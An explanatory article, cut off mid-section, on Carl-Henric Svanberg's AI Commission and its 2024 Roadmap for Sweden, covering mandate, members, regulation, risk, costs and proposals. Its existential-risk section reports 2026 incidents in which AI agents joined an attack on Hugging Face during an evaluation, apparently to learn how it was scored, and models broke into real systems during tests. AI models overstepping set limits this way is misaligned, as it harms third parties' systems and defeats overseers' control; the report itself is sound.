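# Carl-Henric Svanberg and Sweden's AI Commission: the 2024 roadmap, its proposals and what became of them

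## Svanberg and the appointment of the AI Commission

Carl-Henric Svanberg (born 1952) is a Swedish industrialist who ran the telecoms company Ericsson and chaired the oil company BP and the truck maker Volvo. From December 2023 he led the AI Commission (AI-kommissionen), a committee the Swedish government set up to propose ways to strengthen the development and use of artificial intelligence in Sweden. The commission delivered its report, *The AI Commission's Roadmap for Sweden*, on 26 November 2024, seven months before its deadline. The Roadmap contains 75 proposals and starts from the judgement that Sweden is falling behind other countries in AI.

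### Career

Svanberg has a master's degree in applied physics from Linköping and a bachelor's degree in business administration from Uppsala, according to the World Economic Forum's short biography *Carl-Henric Svanberg*. He worked at the engineering group ABB from 1977 to 1985 and at the security company Securitas from 1986 to 1994. He then became chief executive of the lock maker Assa Abloy, and was chief executive of Ericsson from 2003 until the end of 2009. These dates come from Volvo Group's *Carl-Henric Svanberg proposed as new Chairman of AB Volvo* (2011).

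Svanberg joined BP's board in September 2009 and became its chairman on 1 January 2010. That April, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed eleven workers and began a months-long oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. In June, after meeting President Obama about the spill, Svanberg apologised for saying that BP cared about "the small people". He remained chairman until Helge Lund took over on 1 January 2019, as BP (2018) had announced.

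For most of that time he also chaired Volvo, whose shareholders elected him in April 2012. He announced on 21 August 2023 that he would not stand again (Volvo Group, *Volvo Chairman Carl-Henric Svanberg declines re-election*, 2023), and the annual meeting of 27 March 2024 elected Pär Boman to replace him (AB Volvo, 2024). Svanberg therefore still chaired Volvo when the government appointed him and during the commission's first two months of meetings. Biographies that list him as Volvo's current chairman, including the World Economic Forum's, are out of date.

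He has also chaired the Royal Swedish Academy of Engineering Sciences and the European Round Table, a forum for leaders of large European companies. He had run and overseen big industrial firms but had not worked as an AI researcher. The commission drew its technical knowledge from other members.

### How a Swedish government inquiry works

Swedish governments prepare much of their legislation, and many larger reforms, through temporary committees. The cabinet adopts terms of reference to set a committee's questions and deadline, and sometimes to exclude subjects. It then appoints a chair and often members and experts, and a small secretariat does the daily work. The report normally appears in a public series, Statens offentliga utredningar (SOU).

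The responsible ministry then sends the report to agencies, municipalities, companies and associations for written comment, a consultation called *remiss*. The government normally decides what to do only after this. It can put a bill or a budget item before the Riksdag, the Swedish parliament, give an agency an assignment directly, or appoint a further inquiry to work out the details. It can also take no action, since a committee's proposals are not binding.

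Under the ordinance that governs government committees, the AI Commission had to assess what its proposals would cost the state, municipalities, regions and companies. Its terms of reference also required it to suggest how to finance any proposal that raised the state's costs.

### The mandate

Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson promised an AI commission in the government's policy statement in the autumn of 2023. In October, the Sweden Democrat member of parliament Josef Fransson (2023) submitted a written question, *AI-kommissionen*, asking the minister for public administration, Erik Slottner, when the government would decide on the commission's form, members and task. A later question on the same subject, the Riksdag's *AI-kommissionen*, complained that two months had passed without news. It cited a survey by the trade union Akavia in which 65 percent of managers expected their operations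 to use AI within three years, but a majority had no strategy for it.

The government adopted the terms of reference, *Förstärkt AI-förmåga i Sverige* (2023) ("Strengthened AI capability in Sweden"), on 7 December 2023. Kristersson, Slottner and Svanberg presented the commission the next day. Its task was to identify needs and propose measures that could strengthen the development and use of AI "in a sustainable and safe way" (Roadmap by the AI Commission, 2024, English translation). The final report was due on 1 July 2025. Slottner was the minister responsible, and the commission reported to the Ministry of Finance.

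The full terms, reprinted in the reissued Roadmap (AI-kommissionen 2025), divided the work into five assignments. The first covered research, higher education and digital infrastructure, including whether and how the state should help build computing resources for AI. The second covered Sweden's part in shaping international rules, above all through the EU. The third was to propose how public bodies could use AI more. The government cited an estimate by its Agency for Digital Government (Digg) that full use of existing AI technology in public administration would be worth about 140 billion kronor a year. The fourth covered venture capital and innovation, and the fifth security and democracy. The government also hoped the commission would help find a niche in AI where Sweden could become an important partner for others.

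The fifth assignment, on security and democracy, is worded more weakly than the other four. In those, the government asked for proposals, at least where the commission saw a need for them. In the fifth, it asked the commission only to "analyse and describe" how AI could support security and protect open public debate, and to identify questions that needed more research. The government was concerned about hostile actors who use AI to find or create vulnerabilities, and about false information meant to manipulate elections. The terms do not mention the possibility that people might lose control of advanced AI systems. The commission nevertheless proposed an institute for AI security, as Ericsson's *AI Commission delivers urgent roadmap to Swedish government* (2024) noted.

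The commission could discuss what AI might mean for schools, but it could not make proposals about them. The City of Gothenburg (Göteborgs Stad, 2025) later called this a shortcoming and wanted a coming AI strategy to cover both compulsory and upper secondary school. In *The AI Commission should use the time and continue its work*, Högset, Kjäll and Sand (2024), three policy experts at TechSverige, the trade association for Swedish technology companies, also urged the government to extend the mandate to AI in schools.

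### The European rules

The commission's second assignment, on international rules, was partly out of date before anyone had started on it. On the evening of 8 December 2023, hours after the Stockholm presentation, negotiators in Brussels reached political agreement on the EU's AI Act. TechSverige's *Ketchup effect for AI?* (2023) described the two events as "hasty in Brussels and too late in Stockholm". The association welcomed the commission but pointed out that it could no longer influence the most important rules in its field. How Sweden would apply them was still undecided, and the government gave that question to a separate inquiry in 2024.

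The AI Act regulates AI according to the risk of each use. It bans a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. Developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants, have heavier duties. They must document the systems, manage their risks and make human oversight possible. People must be told when they are dealing with a chatbot, and developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, also have duties. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Board kicks off work on uptake of AI* (2024) confirms that the act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Under the 2024 timetable, the bans would apply from February 2025 and most of the rest from August 2026. No company yet had to comply with the act when Svanberg handed over the Roadmap, so anything the commission heard about its burdens was about preparations and expectations.

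The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by contrast, had applied since May 2018. Anyone who handles personal data in the EU needs a legal ground, such as consent or a task in the public interest. They must also collect the data for a stated purpose and keep to what that purpose requires. A hospital that wants to train an AI model on patient records, or two authorities that want to combine their registers, must first show that the law allows it. Sweden's Secrecy Act also limits what Swedish authorities may disclose, even to one another.

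### Members and experts

The government appointed ten members besides Svanberg. Three came from organisations that work on AI. Fredrik Heintz was a professor of computer science at Linköping University, where Svanberg had studied. He said he hoped to contribute technical expertise and experience of AI work in the EU (Linköping University, 2023). Nicklas Berild Lundblad was head of public policy at Google's AI company DeepMind. Martin Svensson led AI Sweden, a national centre with more than 120 partner organisations, including companies, universities, municipalities and state agencies.

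The commission listed the other seven members with their job titles: Anne-Marie Eklund Löwinder, information security specialist; Olof Hernell, head of digitalisation; Ulrika Lindstrand, union president; Marcus Matteby, IT director; Sara Mazur, executive board member; Sylvia Schwaag Serger, professor; and Mathias Sundin, editor-in-chief.

At its first meeting, on 26 January 2024, the commission added seven "high-level experts". Its press release after the meeting listed their employers. Börje Ekholm was chief executive of Ericsson and Martin Lundstedt of Volvo. Mats Granryd was director general of GSMA, the mobile operators' association, and chaired the energy company Vattenfall. Magnus Tyreman had led the consultancy McKinsey in Europe, and Katarina Areskoug had headed the European Commission's office in Sweden. Katrin Westling Palm ran the Swedish Tax Agency and Nils Öberg the Social Insurance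 Agency. Svanberg said the group would bring in current, practical experience from business and administration, and that creating a "Swedish way" on AI required people to work across boundaries from the start.

Some of these experts had ties to the chair or to the eventual proposals. Ekholm and Lundstedt ran two companies that Svanberg had led or chaired, and he still chaired Lundstedt's board at the time of the first meeting. The commission proposed that the Tax Agency and the Social Insurance Agency supply the AI Workshop, a shared AI infrastructure for public bodies, and the two agencies also estimated its cost. The estimate therefore came from agencies that would have to build the Workshop, but that also stood to receive the work.

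Early comments on the membership were friendly. TechSverige called it "perhaps a reasonable mix of backgrounds and skills" and was pleased to see a prominent business leader as chair. In AI Sweden's *Swedish Government establishes new AI commission* (2023), Svensson praised the commission's "broad representation". Neither was neutral, since TechSverige represents the tech industry and Svensson sat on the commission.

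In April 2024 the government added another thirteen experts to the commission, most of them ministry officials. Susanne Ackum, dean of the business school at Linnaeus University, ran the secretariat as chief secretary, with three secretaries and a student who served as deputy.

### Ten months of work and an early report

Heintz said in December that the members had already begun, although the formal work was to start in January. Between then and November the commission held five full-day meetings and 23 digital ones. It also held over 200 meetings with more than 150 organisations and other stakeholders. Ackum told Linnaeus University that the commission had found great interest in AI in every sector, but that "you need help to get started".

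In May 2024 Svanberg announced that the commission would report in the autumn instead of in July 2025. TechSverige's *AI Commission raises the bar for government* (2024) credited the decision to him personally. In his foreword to the Roadmap, he wrote that the technology was moving too fast to wait for "total and complete knowledge", and that people had to find their bearings along the way, settle on principles and a direction, and then act. The commission as a whole said it reported early because it had concluded that weak political leadership was among the biggest problems for AI in Sweden, and it wanted to give the government the basis for a national AI strategy as soon as it could.

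The budget calendar was another reason to report early. The commission wanted money for its proposals in the spring amending budget of 2025, which the government would present in April, and a report on the original date would have come too late.

Svanberg gave the Roadmap to Slottner at a press conference on 26 November, and both men joined Kristersson at a seminar on it at the Stockholm School of Economics, according to the Swedish Ministry of Finance's *AI Commission has presented proposals to the Government*. The commission translated nearly 70,000 words into English in a few days, using AI and machine translation followed by "fairly minimal human post-editing", so the Swedish text is more reliable where exact wording matters.

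Because the commission worked quickly, the Roadmap lacked the impact assessment that Swedish rules require, and the commission had to supply one afterwards. In February 2025 it reissued the report as SOU 2025:12, with sixteen pages on consequences and costs at the front and the Roadmap as an annex. The commission called the assessment an overview and acknowledged that several proposals needed further inquiry before they could be made precise or drafted as legislation. According to the press slides for AI-kommissionen's *Färdplan för Sverige*, twelve of the 75 proposals were requests for new inquiries.

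The commission declared its assignment complete with the February report. TechSverige's experts, Högset and colleagues, asked why a body that had called for urgent work on AI did not set an example by using the months it had saved and carrying on until July. The Ministry of Finance invited comments on 4 March 2025, the date Netnod (2025), a Swedish internet infrastructure organisation, gives for its invitation. The consultation began more than three months after the handover but almost four months before the commission's original deadline.

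## What Svanberg and the commission said about competitiveness, regulation and risk

Svanberg alone signed the foreword to the Roadmap. The other ten members and the high-level experts put their names to the report as a whole, so its text is a position they could all accept. The slides for the press conference on 26 November 2024 are in the commission's name but open with the same argument as the foreword. Svanberg also published an article in the newspaper Dagens Nyheter that day. According to Ericsson, he argued that the Roadmap's completion underlined how urgently politicians had to take the lead.

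### Competitiveness

Svanberg called his foreword "We've done it before". He compared AI with the railway, electricity and the telephone, and argued that Sweden had adapted well to such changes because people trusted one another and opposing interests could compromise. Swedish companies had often taken an early lead in a new technology and become world leaders, as Ericsson did with the telephone. He saw no such company in AI yet. Swedish firms and authorities were already using AI, but their use was scattered and depended on who had the will and the money.

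He did not think a government could plan how people should use AI. He wanted it to supply what he called "traffic rules, fuel supply and targets", along with electricity, computing power and skills. He wrote that AI would become a threat if Sweden stayed passive. The AI-kommissionen slides summarise the same reasoning and list three things that are different this time: Sweden started late, it has no technology leaders, and Europe has regulated fast. Sweden's advantages are its past experience, its trust and "the good conversation".

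According to the joint text, passivity would make it harder for companies to compete and slow the growth of incomes. Public services would decline, and people would then trust them less and be less willing to pay taxes. The AI Commission warned that few people would notice at first because the damage would be gradual. It also cited an estimate that within a few years the public sector would have to deliver 125 percent of today's welfare with 75 percent of today's staff, which means each employee would have to produce about two thirds more than now. For these reasons, the commission called a passive approach "the worst and most risky option".

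The historical comparison supports only part of this. Sweden invested public money in railways in the mid-nineteenth century, when it was one of Europe's poorest countries, and the commission used the example to argue for investing before the evidence is complete. But a list of technologies that turned out well cannot show how much a country loses by adopting one a few years later than its neighbours.

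The commission relied mainly on the Global AI Index for evidence that Sweden was behind. In this index, the British news company Tortoise Media ranks countries by AI capacity. Sweden fell from 17th place in 2023 to 25th of 83 countries in 2024, when it came tenth among EU members, behind Finland and Denmark. The slides also show earlier rankings of 15th and 19th, so the decline had not been steady.

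Tortoise combines seven areas, and Sweden's results in them were very uneven:

| Area of the index, 2024 | Sweden's rank |
|---|---|
| Operating environment | 5 |
| Talent | 15 |
| Commercialisation | 18 |
| Research | 19 |
| Infrastructure | 21 |
| Development | 30 |
| Government strategy | 57 |

Sweden ranked higher in five of the seven areas than it did overall. Its weakest result by far was for government strategy, which covers things such as national AI strategies and public spending commitments. The commission called this a crucial weakness, and the result matched what people had told its members in meetings. But a government can improve this score by adopting and funding a strategy, whether or not companies become more competitive. The commission also proposed using indicators from the same Tortoise index to measure its own programme's success. It acknowledged that no index is perfect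 but judged this one the best available for comparing countries. A country's rank can also fall because others have improved or because the publisher has changed its indicators.

Lund University's *Yttrande över SOU 2025:12 AI-kommissionens Färdplan för Sverige* (2025), a consultation response from members of the university's AI network, contains the most thorough criticism of this evidence. The network found little detailed support either for the benefits of adopting AI on a large scale or for the dangers of not doing so. It noted that the United States leads the index, but that the commission had not shown that American authorities serve their citizens better as a result. It also called the Roadmap's economic forecasts contested. These came from a "rough estimate" of savings by the consultancy McKinsey and the Agency for Digital Government in 2020, and from a report commissioned by Google.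 The network suggested studying the results of AI systems that public bodies have already used for years.

Lund also questioned what the commission meant by being passive. Sweden's current course already includes EU programmes to spread trustworthy AI, but the commission left these out of its description of a Sweden that does nothing new. Earlier work on digitalisation had shown that buying technology does not by itself raise productivity, because organisations usually also have to change how they work.

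Lund thought the Roadmap tacitly assumed that everything improves if it is done with AI. Lindgren, Tucker and Dignum (2024) raised a related objection in *The Swedish AI Commission's Strategic Roadmap Dodges Question Zero*, where "question zero" is whether to use AI for a task in the first place. This criticism is a little too strong, since the commission did write that AI is not the best solution to every problem. But its proposals would mostly push agencies towards using AI, for example by making them report on how they are introducing it. Lund feared that without critical evaluation, such reports would encourage AI for its own sake.

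None of the universities and agencies quoted here, including Lund, wanted the government to wait. Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg criticised the commission's treatment of risk, but agreed that the matter was urgent and called for strong state leadership.

### Regulation

The commission was blunter about regulation on its slides than in the Roadmap. On a slide about Sweden's international position, it advised "Inte reglera för tidigt" ("do not regulate too early"). The AI Act was already in force, so the advice could only concern future rules or how authorities would apply the existing ones.

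In the joint text, the commission drew on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank, had argued that EU regulation often holds back entrepreneurship and innovation. The commission wanted Sweden to work for EU rules that leave room for AI, and it wanted member states to apply the GDPR and the AI Act more uniformly. Many Swedish companies had told it that differences in how countries applied the rules acted as a trade barrier.

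As evidence of the damage, the commission noted that several American companies had delayed their most advanced AI services in the EU or not launched them there at all. It gave two explanations without separating them. In one passage it blamed EU rules on AI and data, and in another it blamed countries' uneven interpretation of them. Applying the rules uniformly would solve only the second problem. The AI Act's duties also did not yet apply at the time.

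The commission had a stronger case on legal uncertainty. Small companies often described the GDPR and the AI Act as perhaps the biggest obstacle to innovation, and officials unsure what the law allowed tended to drop possible AI projects to be safe. Chalmers' *Yttrande angående betänkandet AI-kommissionens Färdplan för Sverige* supports this from the university's own experience. Universities, municipalities and agencies each make their own legal assessment of the same digital services and reach different answers. Chalmers wanted one central body to give quick guidance.

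The commission proposed more money for IMY, the privacy authority that supervises the GDPR in Sweden, to advise companies and run regulatory sandboxes. In a sandbox, a company tries out a new service under IMY's supervision and learns how the rules apply before launching it. The commission also wanted a review of how Sweden applies the GDPR. It left the sandbox that the AI Act requires to a separate inquiry, which the government had started in September 2024.

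Elsewhere in the Roadmap, the commission relied on the AI Act to protect citizens. It described how police and other authorities could combine data from the courts, the Tax Agency, the Social Insurance Agency and social services, and how AI could improve biometric identification, which recognises people by their faces or fingerprints. It wrote that a liberal democracy should not allow broad and uncritical use of such methods, and that the AI Act would prevent this by banning some systems and strictly regulating others. The commission never weighed this protection against the burden it saw the act placing on companies.

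Chalmers made a similar complaint about how the commission treated EU regulation as a whole. It wrote that the commission mainly discussed possible harm to competitiveness and did not consider that the EU could raise safety standards worldwide by setting conditions for access to its market. Lund called the commission's attitude "rather defensive" and thought the real question was how to regulate AI, not whether to.

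The Swedish inquiry's report on applying the act, SOU 2025:101, came out in autumn 2025. The Swedish Ministry of Finance's *Presentationsbilder vid pressträff 6 oktober 2025* (2025) list an AI sandbox among the items in the 2026 budget. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an EU amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The delay is close to what the commission's slide had advised, and it also means that part of the "strict regulation" the commission had counted on to protect privacy will arrive later than planned.

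### Security threats and the proposed institute

In his foreword, Svanberg asked for "particular vigilance" about manipulation, fragmentation and fake news, the only specific dangers from AI he mentioned there. The commission covered much more in its chapter on AI and the security of society, where it distinguished deliberate threats from accidents and unintended failures.

The first intentional threat the commission described was disinformation. Hostile states can now use AI to produce large amounts of text, sound and video aimed at individuals, to weaken trust in the media and public institutions or to influence an election. Criminals use AI to deceive authorities and commit benefit fraud, in a criminal economy that the Swedish police estimate at 100–150 billion kronor a year. AI can also help a lone extremist plan an attack. Language models can help intruders write attack code, and small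 changes to the data an AI system receives can cause it to make a wrong decision. The commission said that weapons that kill without a human decision pose obvious risks, and regretted that international law still did not regulate them clearly.

The commission usually proposed using more AI to counter these threats, and one slide describes AI as often the best countermeasure. The Roadmap gives examples such as software that detects intrusions, searches code for weaknesses or identifies disinformation. The commission asked for 50 million kronor a year for research on AI and cybersecurity at KTH, the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, through the national initiative Cybercampus Sweden.

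The commission noted that seven out of ten IT incidents reported to the civil contingencies agency in 2023 had causes other than attacks. It expected AI to make outages more serious. A hospital can return to paper records for a while, but an authority that depends on AI may have far too much work for its staff to do by hand. It would then have to concentrate on basic needs, and the commission wanted laws that let authorities set aside ordinary procedures when this happens.

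Dependence on foreign suppliers was a harder problem. The ten largest AI platforms in the EU belonged to American and Chinese companies. The commission wanted Sweden to build its own capability in key areas, but also wanted Swedish users to keep access to the best American services. It said that keeping data in a commercial cloud abroad can sometimes make a country more resilient. Lund thought the roadmap lacked a long-term discussion of such dependencies and of the skills people may lose when they rely on AI. The commission set out the choices Sweden faces today, but not how they might change as the technology develops.

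To study the risks, the commission proposed an AI Security Institute, an independent authority near KTH with 30 million kronor a year and a research fund of 50 million. It would:

- conduct and promote research, and publish an annual report on the most important problems with recommendations;
- write guidelines for safe use and development;
- host a laboratory for testing AI systems;
- cooperate with similar institutes abroad and with the large AI companies.

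The defence and security agencies would sit on an expert council with universities and companies. The commission referred to the AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States, Japan and Singapore, and to the international network that countries agreed to form at the May 2024 summit in Seoul. In Swedish, *säkerhet* means both safety and security, so it is unclear from the institute's name whether it should work mainly on attacks or also on AI systems that behave dangerously by themselves.

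One purpose of the institute was to "address concerns about AI". It would draw attention to real risks, and would also have "a clear remit" to point out when its research showed that a risk was imaginary or exaggerated. That is a reasonable job for a research body, but the commission did not spell out what the institute should do about risks that people had underestimated.

The responses to the proposal partly followed the interests of those who wrote them. The Psychological Defence Agency (Myndigheten för psykologiskt försvar), which would get a seat on the council, supported the institute in its *Remissvar på SOU 2025:12 AI-kommissionens Färdplan för Sverige* (2025). Chalmers wanted it in Gothenburg. The defence research agency FOI, in its *Remissvar gällande AI-kommissionens Färdplan för Sverige* (2025), agreed that the state should take responsibility for AI security but advised against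 a new authority. It wanted to strengthen its own research instead and take a leading role. FOI also complained that the commission had not mentioned its work, and the chapter names the agency only in passing, as a participant in a research centre at KTH. FOI also objected that a body that does research should not hand out research money to others, which holds regardless of who gets the task. It suggested that existing funders, such as the Swedish Research Council, should manage the fund.

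### Existential risk

The commission devoted two paragraphs to whether AI could threaten humanity's existence. It conceded that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive, and that some think this could happen within a few years. AGI means software that can handle a wide variety of tasks and is much more capable than today's systems. The commission also acknowledged that such systems might become more capable than people, who would then be unable to stop them. It accepted that society has to take these concerns into account.

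The commission then regretted that parts of the debate had focused on "speculative risks with very low probability". It gave no estimate of this probability and cited no source for it. The only reference in the passage is to the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. The commission repeated the argument that a pause would benefit only malicious actors, since they would ignore it.

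There is a case for the commission's priorities, since fraud and disinformation are already happening and officials can measure and counter them, while nobody can calculate the probability of an event that has never occurred. But that uncertainty is also a reason not to call the probability very low, and when the possible loss is so large, even a small probability can justify precautions. The commission also set a different standard for benefits than for risks. Svanberg argued that Sweden could not wait for complete knowledge before investing in AI, while the commission wanted evidence before society spent effort on the most serious risks.

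Chalmers objected to this passage. It found it remarkable that the commission mentioned existential risk only in passing, in wording that could suggest that only a fringe group took it seriously. Many leading researchers, it wrote, consider the probability of such a catastrophe far from negligible. The Roadmap's own introduction celebrates the 2024 Nobel Prizes of two such researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis. The commission did not mention that both had signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, which ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The commission had finished its work before the consultation opened, so it could not answer Chalmers as a body.

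Olle Häggström, a professor of mathematical statistics at Chalmers and one of Sweden's best-known writers on AI risk, was already worried about the commission eight months before it published the Roadmap. *What Max Tegmark really said about AI risk* (Häggström, 2024) criticised an article by Mathias Sundin, a member of the commission. Sundin had written that the physicist Max Tegmark promised "certain doom" in a Swedish radio programme. Häggström showed that Tegmark had said "probably" and had gone on to describe a hopeful future with AI under human control. He called Sundin's appointment "a small sign of governmental dysfunction". His criticism concerned only one of the eleven members and does not show who wrote the Roadmap's passage on existential risk.

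In a lecture in Lund in May 2025, *AI är mänsklighetens största ödesfråga*, Häggström (2025) set out the argument the commission had dealt with only briefly, though he did not mention the commission. He cited measurements by the evaluation group METR of the length of programming tasks AI could complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. That length had grown from a few seconds in 2019 to about an hour in 2025, doubling roughly every seven months. If the trend continued, AI might soon do AI research itself and improve much faster.

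The commission had described a system that develops a will of its own and sees people as a threat. Häggström argued that a very capable system could do great harm without being hostile if its developers failed to give it the right goals. Nobody yet had a convincing method for doing that, he said. He also described a slower route, in which companies and authorities hand one decision after another to AI because it does the work better, until people no longer govern society. This would start with the kind of efficiency gains that the commission wanted.

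Häggström therefore wanted to slow the development of the most powerful systems. He acknowledged that competition between companies, and between the United States and China, made this difficult, but he thought governments had to overcome it. The commission saw the same competition as a reason not to pause.

Events in 2026 made the word "speculative" harder to defend. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its models broke into real systems during tests and discounted evidence that the systems were real. These incidents fit neither of the commission's categories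 well, since no hostile person directed the attacks and they were more than ordinary malfunctions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that governments should be able to block risky training, though he opposed a general pause. Häggström's *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence* (2026) called AI the greatest single risk factor for the rest of the decade. None of this gives a figure for the probability of extinction, and METR thought the agents' main motive was to learn how the evaluation was scored. But the incidents were a small-scale version of what the commission had treated as remote, because AI systems pursued aims that nobody gave them and got past limits that people had set.

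## What the Roadmap proposed and what it would cost

The Roadmap has three parts. "A solid foundation to build on" covers electricity, telecoms, computing power, data, security, research and access to foreign AI services. "AI for all" covers skills, innovation and the public sector, and "Leadership and governance" covers Sweden's work in the EU and how the government should steer AI policy at home. Of its 75 proposals, 28 have cost estimates and 12 are requests for further inquiries. The AI Commission expected the government and its agencies to carry out the other 35 within existing budgets or with money from another proposal.

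The Roadmap gives no cost for its proposals on electricity and telecoms. The commission backed the government's plan to prepare for an electricity demand of at least 300 terawatt-hours by 2045, more than twice the 2024 level. It also wanted the government to negotiate with companies that build large data centres, so that Sweden gets some benefit from the power they use. On telecoms, it noted that Sweden ranked 21st in the 5G index published by GSMA, the operators' association, and asked an existing inquiry to study how competition law affects mergers. Operators stood to gain from easier mergers, and the head of GSMA was one of the commission's experts.

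### The total cost

The commission's estimates, in millions of kronor, were:

| Area | Years 1–5 | Years 1–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 3,275 | 6,550 |
| Public sector | 2,205 | 2,265 |
| Skills | 2,112 | 2,197 |
| Computing power | 1,505 | 1,755 |
| International positions | 1,105 | 2,180 |
| Innovation | 540 | 580 |
| Security | 450 | 850 |
| Leadership and governance | 175 | 175 |
| Standard amount for inquiries | 120 | 120 |
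| Data | 20 | 40 |
| **Total** | **11,507** | **16,712** |

These are gross costs. The commission was convinced that the programme would bring large savings and higher tax revenue, but it gave no total because it did not think a reliable estimate existed. In its impact assessment, it cited the older estimate of 140 billion kronor a year for the public sector and a calculation that Implement Consulting Group had made for Google. The consultants calculated that full use of generative AI could raise Sweden's annual GDP by about 9 percent within ten years, but by only 2 percent if Sweden was slow. The commission acknowledged that it could not say exactly how its proposals matched the assumptions in these studies, so the government could not use the studies to work out what it would get for its money.

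The commission's terms required it to address financing. It described the proposals as investments that would pay off over time, but named no new income or spending cut to cover the cost, apart from future user fees for the AI Workshop.

Other published totals differ from the table. Ericsson reported 12.5 billion kronor over five years, which matches its yearly figure of "about SEK 2.5 billion per-year". But the yearly cost in the table averages 2.5 billion only over the first three years and then falls to just under 2 billion, so 11.5 billion is the better figure.

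AI-kommissionen's press slides put research at 4.0 billion over five years, compared with 3.3 billion in the table. The unit costs in the impact assessment add up to the amounts in the table, which supports the lower figure. The slides may have included the computers for training and running AI models, which would bring the sum to 3,975 million, but the commission did not explain the difference. The impact assessment also puts the five largest items at about two thirds of the total cost, but they make up 60 percent of the ten-year sum.

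The commission wanted the government to adopt the whole programme. It wrote that adopting half of the proposals would not have half the effect, and Svanberg said the list was "not a smorgasbord". This is a fair point about some of the proposals, since an agency with powerful computers can do little if the law stops it from using its data. But library courses and visiting professorships do not depend on each other. The commission asked for quick decisions on the largest items, but it did not say what to drop if money ran short.

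### Computing power

The commission proposed spending 1,505 million kronor on computing over five years. Of the 845 million for the first year, 300 million was for training AI models, 200 million for running trained models (inference), and 345 million for an AI Factory, an EU co-funded centre for companies and researchers. Each of the next four years would cost 165 million, with 25 million for training, 25 million for inference and 115 million for the AI Factory.

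Training and inference need different machines. During training, a computer processes enormous amounts of data and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The Swedish language model GPT-SW3 has 40 billion of them. Training can take months on many graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at the same time, and requires a lot of memory. Researchers can wait their turn for such a machine, but a computer for inference has to answer a chatbot user's question within a fraction of a second and serve many users at once. The AI Commission thought that Sweden would probably need more computing power for inference than for training, and found that the country had no large facility for inference.

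Swedish AI researchers mainly used Berzelius, a supercomputer at Linköping University bought by the private Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation. It normally ran at full load around the clock, and users could wait several days. The commission expected another supercomputer, Arrhenius, to start at Linköping in 2025. This would not solve the shortage, because it was meant to replace older machines for fields such as physics, chemistry and climate science and was not optimised for large-scale AI training. Arrhenius mattered for AI mainly because it was part of EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing programme, and only organisations that hosted a EuroHPC system could apply to run an AI Factory.

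An AI Factory gives users cheap computing power, training and a secure place to test new services. EuroHPC had reserved up to €20 million over three years for one in Sweden if Sweden contributed €30 million. The commission budgeted €70 million over five years because it added €10 million a year for operation. Users across the EU would have access to the part EuroHPC paid for, and Sweden would control the rest.

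The commission recommended that Sweden use a mix of its own computers and cloud services. Cloud services are quick to start using and suit organisations whose needs vary, but they are expensive for heavy users and can mean losing control of sensitive data. Sweden's own computers would cost less per hour if kept busy, and would remain available in a crisis. The commission also wanted the Swedish Research Council to report every year on whether the country had enough computing capacity.

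The Roadmap also favoured some oversupply of computing power, because easier access can lead people to find new uses for it. Oversupply weakens the case for owning machines, which are cheaper only when they are in use. But Sweden was far from having that problem in 2024, when the queue at Berzelius was several days long.

NAISS's *The AI Commission* (2024) put the cost of the computing proposals at about 1.8 billion kronor over ten years. NAISS is the national organisation for academic supercomputing. Its incoming director, Erik Lindahl, called the proposals "hugely important", but he was not neutral, because NAISS hosted Arrhenius and was preparing the application for the AI Factory.

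### The AI Workshop

Sweden has 290 municipalities, and the smallest have basically the same duties as Stockholm. Many small ones had not started to use AI, while some large state agencies had made much more progress. The Tax Agency ran nearly thirty AI services. It used to need 200 full-time positions to handle about 300,000 business registrations a year, and one of the AI services had freed time for more than 100 employees.

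The AI Commission wanted to spread this capacity through the AI Workshop. Municipalities, regions and state agencies would build and run AI services there, on shared systems that meet the public sector's rules on secrecy and security. They could reuse models that others had developed and get extra computing power from cloud companies. Teams of experts would help small municipalities that had no specialists of their own, first to find suitable uses for AI and then to introduce it. Joining would be voluntary.

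The Tax Agency and the Social Insurance Agency, which would run the Workshop, estimated its cost at 145 million kronor in the first year and 500 million in each of the next four. According to the Commission's impact assessment, they would begin by studying what users needed and setting up a simple test environment. The Workshop would be fully established by the end of the second year and then expand. The state would cover the start-up costs through grants and, where suitable, loans. After five years, users would finance most of it through fees based on their size and usage. The impact assessment describes each year's work but gives only a total cost for the year, so outsiders cannot tell how much would go to staff, equipment or software.

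A state service like the Workshop could take business from private suppliers. The commission argued that the Workshop would not restrict competition unlawfully, because nobody was meeting the need and it would strengthen Sweden's civil defence. The commission left closer legal examination to the two agencies that would run the Workshop.

Some of the savings the commission cited are based on weak evidence. The municipality of Sundsvall tested AI fall sensors with 20 people at a nursing home, and falls decreased by 77 percent. It calculated that using the sensors nationwide would save around 8 billion kronor a year, almost half of what falls among older people cost Sweden in 2020. The result is encouraging, but 20 people in one home are too few to support a national figure. The National Courts Administration had a more solid example, a translation service that cost 90 percent less than sending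 legal texts to an agency, but the expected saving was much smaller, at up to 20 million kronor a year.

The forecast of 125 percent of today's welfare with 75 percent of the staff came from a 2024 report on digitalisation in the municipality of Halmstad. The commission's own population figures support only the forecast of greater demand, since the group aged over 80 would grow by 49 percent during the 2020s and increase the need for care. The working-age group would also grow, by 4 percent, and the commission did not explain why the public sector would lose a quarter of its staff.

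### Sharing data between authorities

The commission's most far-reaching proposal concerned the Secrecy Act. Under the act, an authority may not give secret information to another authority unless a specific rule allows it. The same applies between independent branches of one authority. Legislators have added so many exceptions that the commission described the result as a patchwork. The exceptions often apply to one case at a time, but an agency needs data about many people at once to train a model or look for patterns of fraud.

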